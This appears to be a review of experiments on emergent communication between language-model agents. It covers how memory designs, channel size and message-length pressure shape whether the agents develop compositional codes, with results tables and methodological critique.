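*From Signals to Structure* tests memory most directly. Yashar Talebirad and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.4 mini play a referential game for 200 rounds. The eight objects varied in colour (red or blue), shape (circle or square) and size (small or large). In every round both agents saw four of the objects, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The sender described one of them, the target, in two or three symbols, and both agents then learned what the target had been.

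Every agent could see a record of the last 20 rounds. In the first memory design, agents had nothing else. In the second, each agent also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words, which it rewrote each round. In the third, the notebook was replaced by a list with ten slots, and the agent could edit one slot per round. The fourth added a note for general rules to this list. In the fifth, the game's software compiled a public table of messages that had worked, which both agents could read.

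The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds of three runs, with 27 possible messages. The last column shows how many objects shared their usual message with another object.

| Memory | Accuracy | Topsim | Objects sharing a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and shared table | 83% | 0.00 | 25% |
| Record only | 66% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Record and notebook | 65% | 0.00 | 25% |
| Record and slot list | 53% | 0.18 | 63% |
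| Record, slot list and general note | 46% | 0.12 | 46% |

Agents with a shared table communicated most accurately, but their code had no structure. Both agents could look up the same list, so neither had to find a pattern in it.

The slot list produced structure early, with the first symbol almost always marking colour after 50 rounds, but outdated entries then accumulated and contradicted newer ones. The general note could have recorded that the first symbol marked colour, but by round 30 it had become a set of reminders to reuse mappings that worked, which was already in the agents' instructions.

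### More structure or more ambiguity?

Talebirad and colleagues then compared the notebook with the bare record for channels of 4 to 125 messages. They ran most settings once and repeated three of them.

| Possible messages | Runs | Notebook: accuracy | Topsim | Sharing a message | Record only: accuracy | Topsim | Sharing a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 54% | 0.16 | 61% | 54% | 0.20 | 80% |
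| 25 | 3 | 87% | 0.10 | 33% | 75% | 0.38 | 63% |
| 64 | 3 | 76% | 0.26 | 17% | 58% | 0.25 | 83% |

With 25 messages, agents with a notebook reached an accuracy of 0.867 and a topsim of 0.099, while agents with only the record reached 0.747 and 0.383. The higher topsim of the agents with less memory is weaker evidence for the memory explanation than it seems, because they also used the same message for more objects, which hardly lowers topsim.

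A sender could use one symbol for colour and one for shape, and never mention size. Every object would then share its message with another, yet the code would have a topsim of 0.73. A code that puts colour and shape into the first symbol and size into the second gives all eight objects their own messages and scores only slightly higher, at 0.78. Agents using the code without size would also win 79 per cent of rounds, because the object that differs only in size is among the candidates in just 43 per cent of them. A rough version of this code, partly compositional and partly degenerate, could produce the results for agents with only the record.

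The clearest compositional rule in the study came from a sender with a notebook. It wrote that A meant red, B small, C blue, D circle and E square. It also wrote that it would give colour and shape first and add size only if needed. The receiver kept a list of whole messages, but the pair still won 88 per cent of rounds. In most other runs, both agents ended up with lists of whole messages.

Each average covers only three runs, and the runs vary widely. The published mean and spread for the notebook with 25 messages, together with the one run reported separately, imply topsim scores of about −0.07, −0.04 and 0.41. The same figures for the bare record, which has no notebook, imply 0.29, 0.32 and 0.54. One notebook run thus scored higher than two of the three runs without a notebook. A t test on the published figures gives a p value of about 0.2, and the difference in topsim disappears with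 64 messages.

The experiment also put little pressure on memory. A list of names for eight objects fits easily into 150 words or ten slots, and even the record of 20 rounds has a 93 per cent chance of containing any given object. A compositional code needs six entries and a rule of order, so it saves almost no space. Under the instructions, the sender had to reuse the same code for each object and give different objects distinct codes, which encourages a list of names. The experiment held out no combinations, so the results don't show whether the more structured codes would have helped with new objects. To test the storage argument, researchers would need a world with far more objects than the agents' notes can hold.

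### Why eight messages were too few and a longer record didn't help

The agents rarely found a compositional code, although the exact fit between messages and objects might have encouraged one. Two symbols in three positions give eight messages, just enough for the eight objects, and each position could encode one of the three two-valued attributes. There are 40,320 ways to give each object its own message, and 48 of them use one position per attribute. Of the eight runs with each memory design, some reached at least 66 per cent accuracy and the rest stayed at 56 per cent or below.

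Talebirad and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of spare messages. If the sender uses the same message for two objects and a separate message for each of the rest, it can fix the clash by moving one of the two objects to an unused message. With 25 possible messages, it has 18 unused messages to choose from. With eight, it has only one, and both agents have to settle on it. Early clashes therefore usually lasted for the rest of the run. For notebook agents, accuracy was significantly lower with eight messages than with 25 (p = 0.024).

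Message length may be part of the reason. The eight messages had three symbols each and the 25 had two, and agents generally did worse with three. With 27 three-symbol messages, notebook agents averaged 65 per cent, much closer to the 54 per cent they reached with eight.

With 64 messages, agents that had only the record did badly however long it was. Their accuracy was 50, 34, 52 and 52 per cent with records of 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds, while agents that also had a notebook reached 94 per cent with a ten-round record. Talebirad and colleagues conclude that agents need to consolidate what they have learned, because they can't tell from a record of past rounds which convention to keep. The small size of the world supports this, since 20 rounds already cover nearly all eight objects and another 20 mostly add further examples of the same objects, including any inconsistent ones. But each record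 length had only one run, and with 25 messages a longer record did help, up to 20 rounds.

A notebook also has a weakness, because the sender may change the rules it has written there. With 27 messages, accuracy rose to 77 per cent and then fell to 65 per cent as senders reassigned established messages to different objects.

### Chains of language models

*Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2025) adapted the experiments on chains of people to Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The 27 objects differed in shape, colour and number, with three values for each, and began with random names such as "watopo". Each agent's prompt listed the names of 15 objects. When the agent had to communicate about one of them, the researchers removed that object from the list, so the agent had to work out a name from the other 14. The new name then replaced the old one.

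This procedure creates pressure to generalise but almost no memory pressure. The agent has to name each object as if it were new, but it can always see the rest of the vocabulary.

In six chains of eight generations, the languages became easier to learn but more ambiguous, with the share of names that were unique falling from 71 to 52 per cent. Topsim did not rise significantly, even though the researchers passed on only the vocabulary with the highest topsim in each generation. They suggest the absence of memory pressure as a likely reason. A tighter memory limit might have encouraged agents to reuse parts, but memory pressure alone also favours ambiguity.

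A follow-up, *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), used the same game to compare 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models and 15 mixed pairs. In the final test, pairs of people used about 23 different names for the 27 objects, and pairs of models used about 17. The models' names were also longer. People's success rate rose from 52 per cent in the first round to 80 per cent in the fourth, while the models coordinated in the first round and then stopped improving. Mixed pairs succeeded 66 per cent of the time, and their languages looked more like people's than the models'.

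The game punished ambiguity only lightly. The listener chose among four objects. If two of the 15 objects share a name and the distractors are random, one appears as a distractor in 21 per cent of the rounds in which the other is the target. The listener then guesses right half the time, so the shared name causes failure in about 11 per cent of all rounds in which either object is the target. The researchers suggest that the distractors may not have required specific names, or that the instruction to communicate successfully was too weak. People playing under the same rules kept more of their names distinct, so the models' biases probably mattered too.

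The input also helped the models find parts in the invented names. The prompt listed each object's attributes as English words, and the software that prepares text for the models split the names into chunks. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that the models then only had to connect chunks with attributes.

### A world too large to list

The eight objects in Talebirad and colleagues' game fitted easily into the agents' memory. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) used 4,096 objects and showed each agent at most its last 19 rounds. Each object was a string of four letters from an eight-letter alphabet, and each message had 12 binary symbols. A code could therefore give each letter in the string its own block of three symbols, the minimum needed to distinguish eight letters. The sender was GLM-5 and the receiver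 was DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

A third model, Claude Opus 4.8, periodically read each agent's scored rounds and rewrote that agent's instructions. It worked on the two agents separately and could not see one agent's instructions while rewriting the other's. The table shows accuracy on 99 held-out objects, with eight candidates per round.

| Instructions | No record of past rounds | Last 19 rounds shown |
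|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 25% |
| Rewritten | 45% | 89% |

A receiver could score 59 per cent without knowing what any block meant, because an object with repeated letters gets a message with repeated blocks, and the receiver can look for a candidate with the same pattern. That makes 59 per cent a more useful comparison than the 12.5 per cent that random guessing would score.

Only the agents with both rewritten instructions and a record did better. When the researchers took the record away after training, accuracy stayed at 91 per cent, because the instructions now contained the code. The code was highly compositional, with a posdis of 0.85 and a topsim of 0.47, close to the 0.50 that a perfect code would score on the same objects.

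The code also shows the influence of pretraining. The eight letters had binary numbers in the order the sender's instructions listed them, with the two symbols serving as 0 and 1, so the first letter was 000, the second 001 and so on. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate structure that comes from the game from structure that comes from what the models already know.

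These results also don't show that the short record caused the structure. Agents met only about 460 different objects, so they were under pressure to generalise as well as to save memory, and no condition gave them room for a full list. The sender developed a clean code even when it never saw a record. In that condition, it was the receiver that failed, and its rewritten instructions told it not to assume any fixed code.

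In a second game, a block for each letter no longer fitted. Objects had three letters from an alphabet of six, which makes 216 objects, and messages had eight symbols from a vocabulary of two. Each letter would need three symbols, or nine in total. A code could still treat the letters as digits of a single number in base six and write that number in binary. For example, if k, b and q stand for 3, 5 and 4, the object kbq is

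3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142

and its message is 10001110, with the two symbols again serving as 1 and 0. The receiver has to reverse the calculation. The meaning follows from the letters and a rule, but most symbols depend on several letters, so even a perfect code of this kind has a posdis of only 0.33.

With the original method, agents got at most 11 per cent of new objects right, where chance was 5 per cent. When the researchers gave the receiver the sender's rule, it scored 97 per cent, so it could use the code but hadn't discovered it. Someone who knows what kind of rule to look for can often identify it from three successful examples, but the last 19 rounds contained only 1.2 successes on average.

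Anand and colleagues then changed the record so that it dropped failures before successes. In one comparison, the number of successes an agent could see rose from 1.6 to 13, and accuracy rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The record did not get longer, so which rounds an agent remembered mattered as well as how many.

The sender was also penalised for using one message for two objects, and it was trained before the receiver. It settled on the base-six rule in four of seven attempts. In one failed attempt, the rule was added to the instructions in one rewrite and banned in a later one, because the untrained receiver couldn't decode the messages and every example scored zero. When the sender had settled on the rule, one of ten receivers learned all of it and reached 88 per cent on new objects, while the other nine averaged 14 per cent. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the instructions instead of Claude Opus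 4.8, all four receivers learned the whole rule. The agents and their memory limits were the same, so the difference came from how well the rewriting model could work out the rule.

### Short messages instead of short memories

Language-model agents can also build codes from parts when they are under pressure to keep messages short. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), one agent observes a sick alien and another knows the treatments. Each character they send uses up one second of the time they have to save the patient. The correct treatments change from round to round, so the agents can't memorise them and have to describe a new combination of actions, durations and body parts.

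With a limit of 2,000 characters, the agents kept to English. With a limit of 150, the strongest models often invented codes, but only if they could discuss their previous rounds without a length limit. One pair using GPT-5.4 wrote "@L12gA" to mean a gentle tone near all six faces, lasting 12 seconds and starting from the left. Codes with reusable parts were more common under tighter limits, and agents could sometimes produce and understand combinations they had never used. The published test of this ability is weak because it shows only that they did so at a rate above zero.

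These parts come largely from English. "L" stands for left, "g" stands for gentle, and "12" is unchanged, so the agents shortened a compositional description they already had. Compositional structure can therefore survive pressure to be brief, but the experiment doesn't show how that structure begins.

The experiment also tested newcomers, who saw up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions in which the agents had agreed on their code. Newcomers could ask what a message meant. They asked less often about expressions they could break into parts, such as "12s", than about arbitrary ones, such as "P4", in 30 of the 37 codes that prompted any questions. Seeing more earlier rounds reduced questions about the expressions with parts but not about the arbitrary ones. This agrees with the finding that compositional languages are easier for new learners, and it suggests that arbitrary names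 remain difficult even for agents that can reread every example.

### New quantities without a language to start from

Some participants in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' follow-up marked number by repeating a word, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. This works up to three but soon becomes impractical for larger numbers. *Math Takes Two* tests whether agents can find a better way to express number. A speaker sees a single shape or several arranged in a row, column or grid, and sends a message of at most eight characters, using an alphabet of eight. A listener then picks the matching picture from four. The test includes shapes and quantities that did not appear earlier.

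Ten pairs of people averaged 87 per cent on the test, and the best neural network, trained without any language, scored 72 per cent. The gap was wide for pictures with new shapes (84 per cent against 58 at best) and narrow for those with new quantities (73 against 69). Each pair of people answered only ten test questions, so these figures are rough. The networks' sender and receiver were two halves of one system that learned to compress a picture into symbols and rebuild it, so they were not independent agents.

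Most pairs of people reserved certain positions for the shape, the number of rows and the number of columns. These codes were compositional but failed when a picture needed more values than the symbols or positions allowed. One pair wrote quantities in base three and made no mistakes on test questions with new shapes or quantities. They would have run out of symbols if they had used a separate one for each number, but place value let them use a few digits to express numbers they had never discussed.

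But the people already knew about numerals, and at least one member of each pair had a technical background. They also kept notebooks throughout. The networks had no prior knowledge of numerals, but Cooper and Cooper did not vary the networks' memory or measure whether their messages had parts.
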